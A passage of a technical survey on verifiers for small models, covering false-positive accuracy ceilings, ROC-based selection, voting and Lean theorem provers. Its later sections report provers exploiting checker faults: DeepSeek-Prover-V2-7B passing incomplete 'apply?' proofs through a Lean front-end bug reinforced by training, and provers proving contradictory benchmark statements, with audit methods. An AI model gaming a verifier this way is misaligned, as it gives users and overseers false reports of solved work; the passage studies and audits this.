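On a hard exercise, an accepted program has a 63 percent chance of being wrong, whichever attempt produced it. The average across all exercises starts at 16 percent and climbs towards 63 because most easy exercises get an answer on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The best limit is two attempts when c = 1, one when c = 4, and zero when c = 10, where even the first attempt loses value on average.

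With no limit on attempts, this generator would end with 72 percent of exercises right and 28 percent wrong. Stopping after one attempt gives 56 percent right, 11 percent wrong and 33 percent unanswered. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong program does, which Stroebl and colleagues did not measure in any real application. The best limit also varied between models. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

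Their experiments also cover only code, and people wrote the tests. Deployed systems often use tests written by a language model, and these may also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues did not check whether the models had seen the exercises in training, or try to improve programs that had passed. The models are old, and a newer small model with a higher p on these exercises would have a higher ceiling if a stayed the same. The formula would still apply, though, and the ceiling would still be low on any problem hard enough to make p small.

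### Verifiers that give scores

For a verifier that gives scores, t and a depend on the acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold can lower t and a but never increases them. The graph of t against a across all thresholds is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a given problem, p and this curve together determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and resampling with a threshold, which the paper calls rejection sampling.

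For rejection sampling, the reason is visible in the odds formula. The ratio t / a is the slope of a straight line from the graph's origin to the point for the chosen threshold. As the threshold rises, that point moves towards the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve there, m, and accuracy approaches

limit = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

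If m is 100 and p is 5 percent, the limit is again 84 percent. Getting close to it takes many attempts, since the average number needed is 1/s and s shrinks as the threshold rises. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin, and a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy.

Best-of-N has the same limit, because with many attempts only the top of the score range matters. For a finite N, its accuracy is

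accuracy(N) = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(a)^(N − 1) da

ψ(a) = (1 − p)(1 − a) + p(1 − t(a))

Here ψ(a) is the chance that an attempt scores below the threshold at which the verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers. The subtracted term is the chance that a wrong answer scores highest. Any of the N attempts could be that answer. It must be wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 attempts must all score lower. The integral averages the chance that they do over the scores of wrong answers.

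The coat problem shows that false positives can reduce accuracy to zero. Suppose the model makes only the five attempts in the earlier table, each equally often, so p is 20 percent. Rejection sampling is right 25 percent of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 50 percent with a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8 it is never right, because the verifier accepts only the wrong answer 80. Best-of-N accuracy rises to about 30 percent at N = 3 and then falls towards zero, because large batches nearly always include that answer. The slope at the origin is zero, so both methods have a limit of zero. Trained reward models can fail the same way when N is large.

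Results with a few attempts say little about this limit. With two attempts, best-of-N improves on a single attempt by

gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

where A, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Two verifiers with the same A therefore perform equally at N = 2, but their curves can have very different slopes at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without knowing more about the curve, early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of zero or of 100 percent.

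One experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, as verifiers. Each verifier scored every answer five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was the final score. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy with two or three attempts per problem, but a gap opened as the number of attempts grew.

Rejection sampling also did better than best-of-N with the same average number of attempts on both GSM8K and MATH500, though best-of-N caught up when given more attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate for equal compute when the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. A plausible reason is that rejection sampling can stop as soon as a high-scoring answer appears and continue when none has, while best-of-N always makes exactly N attempts.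 However, best-of-N uses a predictable amount of compute and can run all its attempts at once.

### Getting past the ceiling

The ceiling applies to a program that returns an accepted answer without using any other information. A program can instead collect many accepted answers and return the most common one. This returns the correct answer if the verifier accepts it more often than any single wrong answer, even when accepted wrong answers outnumber it in total.

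In the example with p = 0.1 percent, the verifier accepts a correct answer on 0.1 percent of attempts and a wrong one on about 1 percent. If the wrong ones are spread evenly over a hundred different answers, each appears a tenth as often as the correct answer. With enough attempts, a vote among the accepted answers would almost always return the correct one, while resampling can reach only 9 percent accuracy. But voting needs a lot of computation, because it takes about 10,000 attempts to collect ten votes for the correct answer.

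The vote can also do worse than resampling. If one wrong answer accounted for 0.2 percent of attempts after checking, it would nearly always win the vote. The lax check on the coat, which accepts any price above 60 dollars, accepts 72 twice, 80 once and 75 once. Resampling is therefore right a quarter of the time, while a vote over many such attempts returns the wrong answer, 72.

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, combined checking with voting on a word-sorting task, using a small Qwen3.5 model. Their check confirmed only that an answer contained the same words as the question, so it could accept words in the wrong order. Before the vote, they removed answers that failed the check, which raised accuracy from 74.2 to 92.2 percent on 384 inputs, correcting 69 answers and spoiling none. A check that never rejects a correct answer can't spoil a correct vote, because it removes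 votes only from wrong answers. The baseline was an unfiltered vote, so the result shows that a check can help voting even if it accepts some wrong answers, but it doesn't measure the advantage over resampling.

A second check can also raise the ceiling by lowering a in the same formula. Suppose two checks each accept every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to accept cuts a to 0.01 percent, which raises the ceiling at p = 0.1 percent from 9 to 91 percent. *T1* (2025), which studies small models, uses a tool-based check as an extra filter of this kind. It proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that rejecting more wrong answers makes best-of-N more accurate.

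The calculation depends heavily on the checks making independent errors. If the second check accepts every wrong answer that the first accepts, it removes no more of them. Iyengar examined this with eight language models judging answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than a small model. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct ones from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The average ceiling on accuracy stayed at about 72 percent.

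On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7 percent. The average ceiling rose from 56.9 to 63.8 percent, and the share of questions answered correctly with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar proves that, on a given problem, extra verdicts raise the ceiling exactly when they increase the ratio t / a. Whether they do depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, which must be measured on answers already known to be right or wrong.

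## Small theorem provers with a Lean proof checker

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the accuracy ceiling disappears, and a proof checker comes closest to this ideal. Lean, the programming language for writing mathematics, has therefore become a major testing ground for small models with search. A theorem and its proof in Lean can be as short as this:

```
theorem minus_nothing (a b : Nat) (h : b = 0) : a - b = a := by
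  rw [h, Nat.sub_zero]
```

The first line states that if a and b are natural numbers and h is a proof that b = 0, then a − b = a. The second line is the proof script, a list of commands called tactics. While the script runs, Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. Here the only goal is a − b = a. The tactic "rw", short for "rewrite", uses h to replace b with 0. It then uses Nat.sub_zero, a library fact about subtracting zero, to turn a − 0 into a. The goal is now a = a, which "rw" proves automatically, so no goals remain.

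Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean checks their results. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) explains that a Lean theorem is a type and a proof is a value of that type, much as 3 is a value of the type "natural number". Running the script builds such a value. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in it and rejects the proof if a faulty tactic has built a broken one.

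Suppose a model omits h and writes only "rw [Nat.sub_zero]". Lean stops with an error because the goal contains no "− 0" to rewrite. The error message gives the line and the current goal, and some search methods feed both back to the model.

### Why a sound checker suits search

A sound checker removes both the selection gap and the ceiling. If any attempt contains a valid proof, Lean identifies it, so coverage is the share of theorems for which the user gets a proof. This assumes that the formal statement means what its author intended and that the software around the kernel works correctly. The program must also reject any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and confirm that the model has not changed the statement. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies both rules.

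Lucky guesses are much less of a concern in Lean than on MATH, where a wrong argument can end in the right number, because Lean checks the argument itself. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) found in *Compile to Compress* that checking proofs took negligible time compared with generating them.

Lean rejects a proof with a small slip in it, even if the idea is good. When Li and colleagues collected the errors of an 8-billion-parameter prover on school competition problems, about 16 percent were references to names that Lean did not recognise, a mistake that a mathematician might overlook. Formal proof therefore removes false positives but lowers p, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

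### Sampling whole proofs

In the simplest method, the model receives the theorem and writes some reasoning, then a complete proof. Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and the program uses no other output from Lean. Each new attempt starts from the theorem alone.

The usual benchmark is the test half of miniF2F, which has 244 Lean statements, mostly from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August 2025, Lin, Tang and colleagues reported in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that their 8-billion-parameter model proved 84.6 percent of them within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 82.4 percent with the same number of attempts. In June 2026, Leang and colleagues reported 86.1 percent for Pythagoras-Prover-4B, again with 32 attempts.

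The DeepSeek model has about 80 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 37 billion of them for each token, so its computation per token is closer to five times as large. The two models' accuracy differs by only about five theorems.

The share of theorems proved rises slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 32 to 8,192 attempts, 256 times as many, raised it from 84.6 to 90.2 percent for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, or about 14 more theorems. If the unsolved share kept shrinking at that rate, halving it would take several thousand times as many attempts. This is the power-law growth described earlier, and a perfect verifier does not speed it up.

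### Searching one tactic at a time

A tactic-level prover consults Lean after every step. NanoProof has 1 billion parameters, and Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. Its search repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses a goal to work on, favouring goals that look close to a proof but also trying ones it has explored less.
2. The model reads that goal and proposes up to six tactics, each at most 24 tokens long.
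3. Lean runs each tactic. The program discards those that cause an error and records the goals that the others leave.
4. The same model estimates how many more steps each new goal needs, and the program uses the estimates to choose the next goal.

Lean supplies the exact goals that remain after each step, which the model would otherwise have to work out. Lean also lets a prover split a proof into parts. To show that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, a prover can treat zero and non-zero values of each number separately, which leaves four goals. NanoProof can work on these in any order and use more of its budget on the hard ones. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but the prover must then prove every goal that tactic leaves.

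A step that Lean accepts may still be useless. During training, NanoProof proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) with 30 tactics, and a clean-up program cut the proof to three. Lean doesn't measure whether a step is worth pursuing, so NanoProof relies on the model's own estimates. These estimates are an unreliable verifier, although Lean reliably checks the finished proof. A bad estimate can waste computation or make the search miss a proof, but it can't cause Lean to accept an invalid one.

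NanoProof proved 50.8 percent of miniF2F with 16 searches per theorem, each running for 512 rounds of the steps above. That is far below the whole-proof models, but searching by tactic is probably not the main reason. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover-V2, which reached 82.4 percent. That 7-billion-parameter model also searches by tactic, but it started from a pretrained language model. They leave open whether tactic search or whole-proof generation is better for the same total computation.

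### Repairing failed proofs

A third method still generates whole proofs but uses Lean's error messages. When a proof fails, the program gives the model the proof and the errors, and the model writes a corrected version. Goedel-Prover-V2 can do this twice per attempt. With 32 attempts, repair raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F from 84.6 to 86.7 percent.

Each of those attempts can contain three proofs, so a fair comparison would use more than 32 fresh proofs. With repair, 1,024 attempts, or at most 3,072 proofs, solved 89.3 percent of the theorems. Fresh sampling needed 4,096 proofs to match that. Repair therefore needed at least a quarter fewer proofs on this benchmark, though the model also has to process a longer prompt for each repair.

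Li and colleagues give a simple condition for when repair is better. Let p be the chance that a fresh proof is valid, so that n fresh proofs succeed with the usual probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and let r be the chance that a repair is valid. They compare fresh sampling with a search that chooses at random, before each new proof, between starting again and repairing any one of the failed proofs so far. Before the i-th proof there are i options, of which only one is a fresh start. The expected number of fresh starts is therefore H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is only about 4.7 when n is 64. The chance of success is roughly

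mixed(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^(H_n) × (1 − r)^(n − H_n)

This is higher than the chance with fresh proofs alone when r is greater than p. For example, if p is 0.1 percent and r is 1 percent, 64 fresh proofs succeed about 6 percent of the time and the mixed search about 45 percent. If p is 5 percent and r is still 1 percent, fresh proofs succeed 96 percent of the time and the mixed search only 57 percent. Repair should help most on theorems that the model almost never proves from scratch.

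Their experiment fits this, though the numbers are small. Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, a prover with 8 billion parameters, had failed on 55 miniF2F theorems in 64 attempts. After being trained to repair proofs, it solved 6 of these theorems with 64 fresh proofs and 11 by repeatedly repairing failed ones. On theorems of medium difficulty, the two methods did equally well.

Repair can also fail to fix a proof. Leang and colleagues argue that later versions often inherit a logical mistake from the first, and that starting over avoids it. They compared two 32-billion-parameter provers on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 with 1,024 fresh proofs per problem, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts that included repair. They estimate that the two used similar amounts of computation despite the different numbers of attempts,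 because a repair prompt contains thousands of tokens that the model must process again for every token it writes. The models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by dividing a fixed number of proof attempts between fresh starts and repairs by the same model. Its provers also receive similar proofs from a library of verified ones. On four of five benchmarks, once the budget allowed several chains of repairs, accuracy was highest with the longest chains tested, 16 attempts each. On PutnamBench, the hardest benchmark, chains of eight did better because each chain was so unlikely to succeed that running more of them helped more than making them longer.

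The table compares results on miniF2F. An "attempt" means something different for each method, so equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal computation.

| Prover | Parameters | Search | Budget per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 1B | One tactic at a time | 16 searches of 512 rounds | 50.8% |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 4B | Whole proofs | 32 proofs | 86.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 4B | Whole proofs | 2,048 proofs | 89.8% |
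| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8B | Whole proofs | 32 proofs | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8B | Whole proofs | 8,192 proofs | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8B | Repair | 32 attempts of up to 3 proofs | 86.7% |
| OProver-8B | 8B | Repair, with similar proofs as examples | 32 attempts of several proofs | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671B (37B active) | Whole proofs | 32 proofs | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671B (37B active) | Whole proofs | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |

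The largest gain from a longer search comes from Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, released in July 2026. The model activates 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, so it is small only in the computation it uses. It works as an agent that edits files, runs Lean and revises its proof until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. Mistral AI gave it eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied only how long each attempt could run.

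| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The verifier, the model and the number of attempts stayed the same throughout, so extra computation alone raised the total more than thirteenfold. This is strong evidence against any general claim that the amount of search matters little. However, the extra tokens went into long attempts in which the model could respond to Lean's feedback, so the result is weak evidence of what additional independent attempts would achieve.

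### What training on checked proofs adds

Small provers also use Lean during training. In a common loop, a model attempts a large collection of theorems, Lean rejects the invalid proofs, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then repeats the process. Reinforcement learning also uses Lean, rewarding the model for proofs that pass.

Better-trained models prove more theorems with the same search budget. With 32 attempts per theorem on miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025, proved 57.6 percent of the theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 75.6 percent, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 84.6 percent. Giving Goedel-Prover-SFT 100 times as many attempts raised its score only to 62.7 percent. The newer models also started from better language models, so training on checked proofs doesn't account for the whole improvement.

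Ma and colleagues raised OProver-8B's score on miniF2F, with 32 attempts, from 79.5 to 91.8 percent through three rounds of proving, repairing and retraining. The finished model still scored 87.7 percent when they allowed only the first proof in each attempt, with no repairs. The same restriction cut its PutnamBench score from 9.0 to 5.7 percent, so feedback during the search mattered more there in relative terms. Repairs also gave the model more proofs per attempt, so these differences include the benefit of extra tries.

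The clearest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two versions of Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B. One trained only on correct proofs that the original model had written. The other trained on about half as many examples, a mixture of correct proofs and repairs. The table gives the number of problems solved out of the 660 they used from PutnamBench.

| Training and search | 64 proofs | 128 proofs | 256 proofs |
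|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh proofs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Further training on correct proofs, fresh proofs | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Training on repairs, random choice of what to repair | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Training on repairs, learned choice of what to repair | 20 | 23 | 25 |

The original model solved no more problems when it generated four times as many fresh proofs. With 256 proofs, more training on correct proofs added six problems, learning to repair failed proofs added five, and a second model that scored failed proofs by how promising they looked added the last four. Each gain is only a few problems, and the repair step combines training with search because the original model had not learned to use error messages. A much larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also wrote explanations for the first set of repair examples.

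Larger models also helped train the other small provers. Goedel-Prover-V2 was first trained on proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including its 671-billion-parameter version, which the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 later outscored. Pythagoras-Prover's early training data included proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. In one part of that work, Lean accepted proofs for only 28 percent of about 850,000 statements. The small model benefits from this searching and filtering without repeating it, and a comparison of attempts at test time leaves out that work.

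Specialised training can matter more than size. Ma and colleagues list a PutnamBench score of 1.2 percent for Kimi-K2.5, a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters, and 9.0 percent for OProver-8B. Kimi-K2.5 had no repair rounds, but it also scored lower than the restricted version of OProver-8B on miniF2F, with 76.6 percent compared with 87.7 percent.

Training can also reduce the benefit of search. Lin and colleagues found that late in training, their models succeeded more often with one attempt but less often with 32, because the attempts had become too similar. They countered this by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version. Varied attempts are useful when the checker is sound, because a single valid proof is enough, however unusual, and the checker rejects the failed ones.

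Training tolerates verifier errors better than final selection does, because one invalid example among millions has little effect on the model, while an invalid proof that passes final selection gives the user a wrong answer. Pythagoras-Prover's last training stage used about 2 million examples, many of which Lean had never checked. Leang and colleagues tested 2,000 of the unchecked examples and found 87.8 percent valid.

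### Whether the limit moves to the generator

A perfect checker removes the selection gap, so every remaining failure is a theorem for which the search found no proof. With 32 fresh proof attempts per theorem, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B fails on 15 percent of miniF2F. The best 8-billion-parameter version in Li and colleagues' experiment fails on 96 percent of PutnamBench. OProver-8B does better, solving 9.0 percent of PutnamBench, but that still leaves more than 600 problems unsolved.

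Nearly all of those problems have proofs that Lean would accept. The leaderboard that Li and colleagues reproduce lists 668 problems solved by a larger system, Aleph, at a budget of 1,400 dollars and 500 at 100 dollars. Small provers have the same kind of checker, so the checker can't be the reason they fail. They differ from Aleph in the model writing the proofs and in how much computation they can use, and the scores alone can't separate the effects of the two.

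High scores on miniF2F may also overstate how well small provers handle unfamiliar theorems. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 4,028 statements of routine facts that seemed to be missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Given 16 attempts at each statement, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 13, or 0.32 percent. Some of the statements are false, but experts proved 78 percent of a sample of 138 that no model had proved.

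That score probably understates the model's ability. The 32-billion-parameter model proved 17.7 percent with one attempt and up to two repairs, although the two models are only 3.5 points apart on miniF2F. Liu and colleagues used a much newer version of Lean than Lin and colleagues did, and names in the library change between versions. Only the larger model received error messages, which it could use to correct outdated names. This may explain part of the difference, but nobody has tested it.

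Leang and colleagues built a milder test, MiniF2F-ALF, by rewriting the miniF2F statements, for example by generalising them or changing their numbers. Every prover they tested lost accuracy. Pythagoras-Prover-4B fell from 86.1 to 83.2 percent and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B from 88.1 to 83.6 percent. The drop is consistent with some memorisation of the original benchmark, but some altered statements may be harder. Pythagoras-Prover's smaller loss is weak evidence of better reasoning, because its training data included statements altered in much the same way.

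Even the original scores depend on the test setup. Ma and colleagues measured Goedel-Prover-V2-8B at 79.4 percent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with the 84.6 percent that Lin and colleagues reported. This difference is larger than the model's reported lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which weakens the claim that it beats a model 80 times its size. A safer claim is that the best small provers are close to the larger 2025 model on school competition problems.

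On hard theorems, the generator becomes the limit, but the checker still affects how good the generator's next attempt is. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, a large general-purpose model, on 100 PutnamBench problems. Independent attempts almost never proved the hardest problems, and letting the model revise its proofs after Lean's feedback improved results more than any other feature they added. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of Lean's error messages by having a model revise its failed proofs without seeing them. Accuracy fell significantly, even though Lean still accepted and rejected proofs as before.

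## What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The case for Lean as a sound verifier assumed that the formal statement is right and that the software around the kernel works. Whether an accepted proof answers the original question depends on three separate things:

1. The kernel checked this proof, and the proof has no gaps or added assumptions.
2. The formal statement means the same as the original problem.
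3. The assumptions in the statement do not contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a statement with contradictory assumptions is "vacuously" true and usually has a trivial proof.

A sound kernel settles only the first, and only if the surrounding software actually sends it the proof.

### Incomplete proofs that passed

In April 2025, Ren, Shao and colleagues reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that their 671-billion-parameter model had solved 49 PutnamBench problems. Their 7-billion-parameter model, writing proofs without reasoning first, solved 13 that the larger one had not. They presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. With 1,024 attempts in this mode, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the large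 one solved only 16. This was odd because the large model did better in the same mode on every other benchmark in the paper.

Within a day, users of the Lean community's forum noticed that both of the small model's published PutnamBench proofs were incomplete (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion started by Jiang, 2025). Both proofs used a tactic called "apply?", which searches Lean's library for facts that might prove the current goal. If no fact finishes the goal, the tactic prints suggestions and fills the gap with the same placeholder that "sorry" uses.

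Lean normally warns that such a theorem is incomplete. In Lean 4.9, the version Ren and colleagues used, the warning could disappear if the proof also left one of Lean's internal type levels unresolved, as happens in a detour through Cardinal.toNat. Lean then reported no error and did not store the theorem. DeepSeek's checking program apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it counted the proof as a success. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, stresses that the fault was in Lean's front end, the software that processes proof scripts and reports the results. The kernel made no mistake because Lean never sent it these proofs.

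Forum users identified three faulty proofs, two for PutnamBench and one for the validation half of miniF2F. Lean's "#print axioms" command, which lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, would have caught all three. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms, and an incomplete proof normally adds another, sorryAx. For the faulty proofs, the command in Lean 4.9 instead reported that no theorem of that name existed, which is also a reason to reject them. The other 438 published miniF2F proofs passed the axiom check.

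DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to Jiang's discussion, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7-billion-parameter model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek also lowered one row of the miniF2F validation results from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18 and removed the faulty proof from its published files.

One participant took the lower number as evidence that the large model had used the fault too, since the table was labelled with that model's name. But a smaller prover may have written the faulty step. According to the notes in the paper's first version, most of the validation results came from the training process, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover worked on parts of each problem.

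The 49 PutnamBench solutions fared better. In June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who validates entries for the benchmark's leaderboard, ran them through an independent checker called SafeVerify, and all passed. But two were valid proofs of the wrong theorems, because mistakes in the formal statements had made them much easier than the original problems. With the corrected statements, DeepSeek's total fell to 47.

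### Why search and training find such faults

Ren and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 for each proof that passed the check and 0 for each that failed. An incomplete proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one, so training makes similar proofs more likely. For this to happen, the model only has to produce the faulty pattern once by chance, without any notion of cheating. Reinforcement learning gives it many chances because it samples many proofs of each theorem. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* describes sampling 32 proofs for each of 256 problems in every round of training.

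Search has a similar effect without changing the model. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false proof that passes, the chance of at least one is about 3 percent in 32 attempts and more than 99.9 percent in 8,192. On a theorem that the model cannot prove, every accepted proof is false, so the accuracy ceiling described earlier is zero.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems to compare independent whole proofs with a tree search that proposes intermediate goals in ordinary language. The search favours branches whose proofs compile, so a false proof that compiles can also steer it. They then ran an axiom check on every proof that had passed and removed those that depended on sorryAx.

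| Search | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With four times as many whole proofs, the model seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those solutions passed the audit. Tree search found more valid proofs and also more false ones. At 128 attempts, about 43 percent of its apparent solutions were false, almost the same share as for whole proofs, so these data give no evidence that tree search produces a higher share of false proofs. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search method. Each figure comes from a single run.

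The same audit found no false proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover, and none from the DeepSeek model on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks. As with unit tests, the rate of false positives depended on the generator as well as the verifier. The fault therefore does not explain the small provers' miniF2F scores.

Updating Lean did not reliably solve the problem. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15, which stored the false theorems but made them depend on sorryAx. A scan of the proof text for the word "sorry" missed them. Accounts also differ on when the fault was repaired. Participants in Jiang's discussion found it only in versions up to 4.12, while *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) dates the repair to version 4.20. The two accounts may describe different symptoms of the same behaviour.

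### An audit of published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B, which is much larger than a small model. All 635 passed a kernel-level check under the standard trusted base, which is the software and axioms, including Lean's compiler, that the audit assumes are correct.

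When the check no longer trusted the compiler, all the DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 Kimina proofs failed. Those 11 used "native_decide", a tactic that proves a goal by running compiled code and accepting the answer. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so a compiler bug could let a false statement through. The failures show only that these proofs rely on more software, not that the 11 theorems are false.

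DeepSeek's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek originally published 439 miniF2F proofs and later withdrew a faulty one, and the audit's total of 438 matches the remaining collection. The audit also did not cover PutnamBench, where most of the known false proofs appeared.

Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 in this way because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were only the problem statements with "sorry" in place of each proof. Vamshi and Yang partly filled this gap by running the 8-billion-parameter version themselves. The model proved 82.4 percent of the test problems with 32 whole-proof attempts at each, and every accepted proof passed the axiom check.

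*ProofGate* also used SBERT, a language model that measures how similar two texts are, to compare each formal statement with the original problem, and flagged 15.2 percent of DeepSeek's miniF2F-test items as misaligned. Similarity is only a rough guide to whether two statements are equivalent, since replacing "less than" with "at most" barely changes the text but can make a theorem false. The 15.2 percent figure is more believable because it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation, although the two methods may have flagged different problems.

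Larger language models also struggle with this comparison. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 92 problems from four other benchmarks for six kinds of error. It found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. That is good enough for choosing which statements an expert should read first, but not for deciding which are wrong.

### Wrong and contradictory statements

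Errors in a statement can be hard to see. Lean gives every calculation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined or uses a different kind of number. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. So "a − b + b = a" is false for natural numbers in Lean, since the left side is 3 when a = 2 and b = 3.

A miniF2F problem called mathd_algebra_275 shows how this can produce a contradiction. It assumes that

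(11^(1/4))^(3x − 3) = 1/5

and asks for a proof that (11^(1/4))^(6x + 2) = 121/25. In one Lean version, the exponent 1/4 was a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and any power of 1 is 1, the assumption became 1 = 1/5. Rute's discussion of the *ProverBench* dataset (2025) includes a report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used this contradiction to prove the theorem, while Kimina's prover did not find it. A human reader would probably have stopped to question the problem, but a prover earns credit for any valid proof.

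ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover, had contradictions of another kind. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The Lean version declared this as an axiom about every linear function, including the one that always returns zero, which gives 0 = 3. One participant in the ProverBench discussion estimated that about a third of the dataset used axioms. Some of those axioms may have been harmless, but a prover could use any contradictory one to prove any statement.

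Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could confirm the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of the confirmed defects were axioms in ProverBench. The unconfirmed warnings are weaker evidence. For example, a possible division by zero may be harmless in context.

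Bad statements can also make a prover look worse, because even thousands of attempts at an impossible statement are wasted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements whose defects had made them impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then proved three and the 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover proved two, where both had scored zero before. Statements that are too weak can instead make a prover look better. When the team used a version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, in which such statements had been repaired, pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel in a single score.

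The same problem arises outside benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Harmonic's proving system, Aristotle, solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. No one noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof is a useful warning sign, as is a sudden jump in the number of problems solved.

### How to audit a proof

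No single check catches all these failures. The table lists the main failures, based on the cases above and the tools that forum users and Ammanamanchi et al. recommend.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file and scan for "sorry" | Ordinary errors and visible gaps | Gaps that a tactic adds without a warning |
| List the theorem's axioms | Hidden gaps, added axioms and reliance on the compiler | A changed or mistaken statement |
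| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Invalid proofs that bypassed the first kernel check | A theorem that Lean never stored |
| Compare with a trusted copy of the statement | A missing theorem or a changed meaning | Mistakes in the trusted copy |
| Try to disprove the statement or derive a contradiction | False and vacuous statements | A true statement that is easier than intended |
| Have an expert compare it with the original problem | Missing conditions and mistranslations | Subtle mistakes that the expert overlooks |

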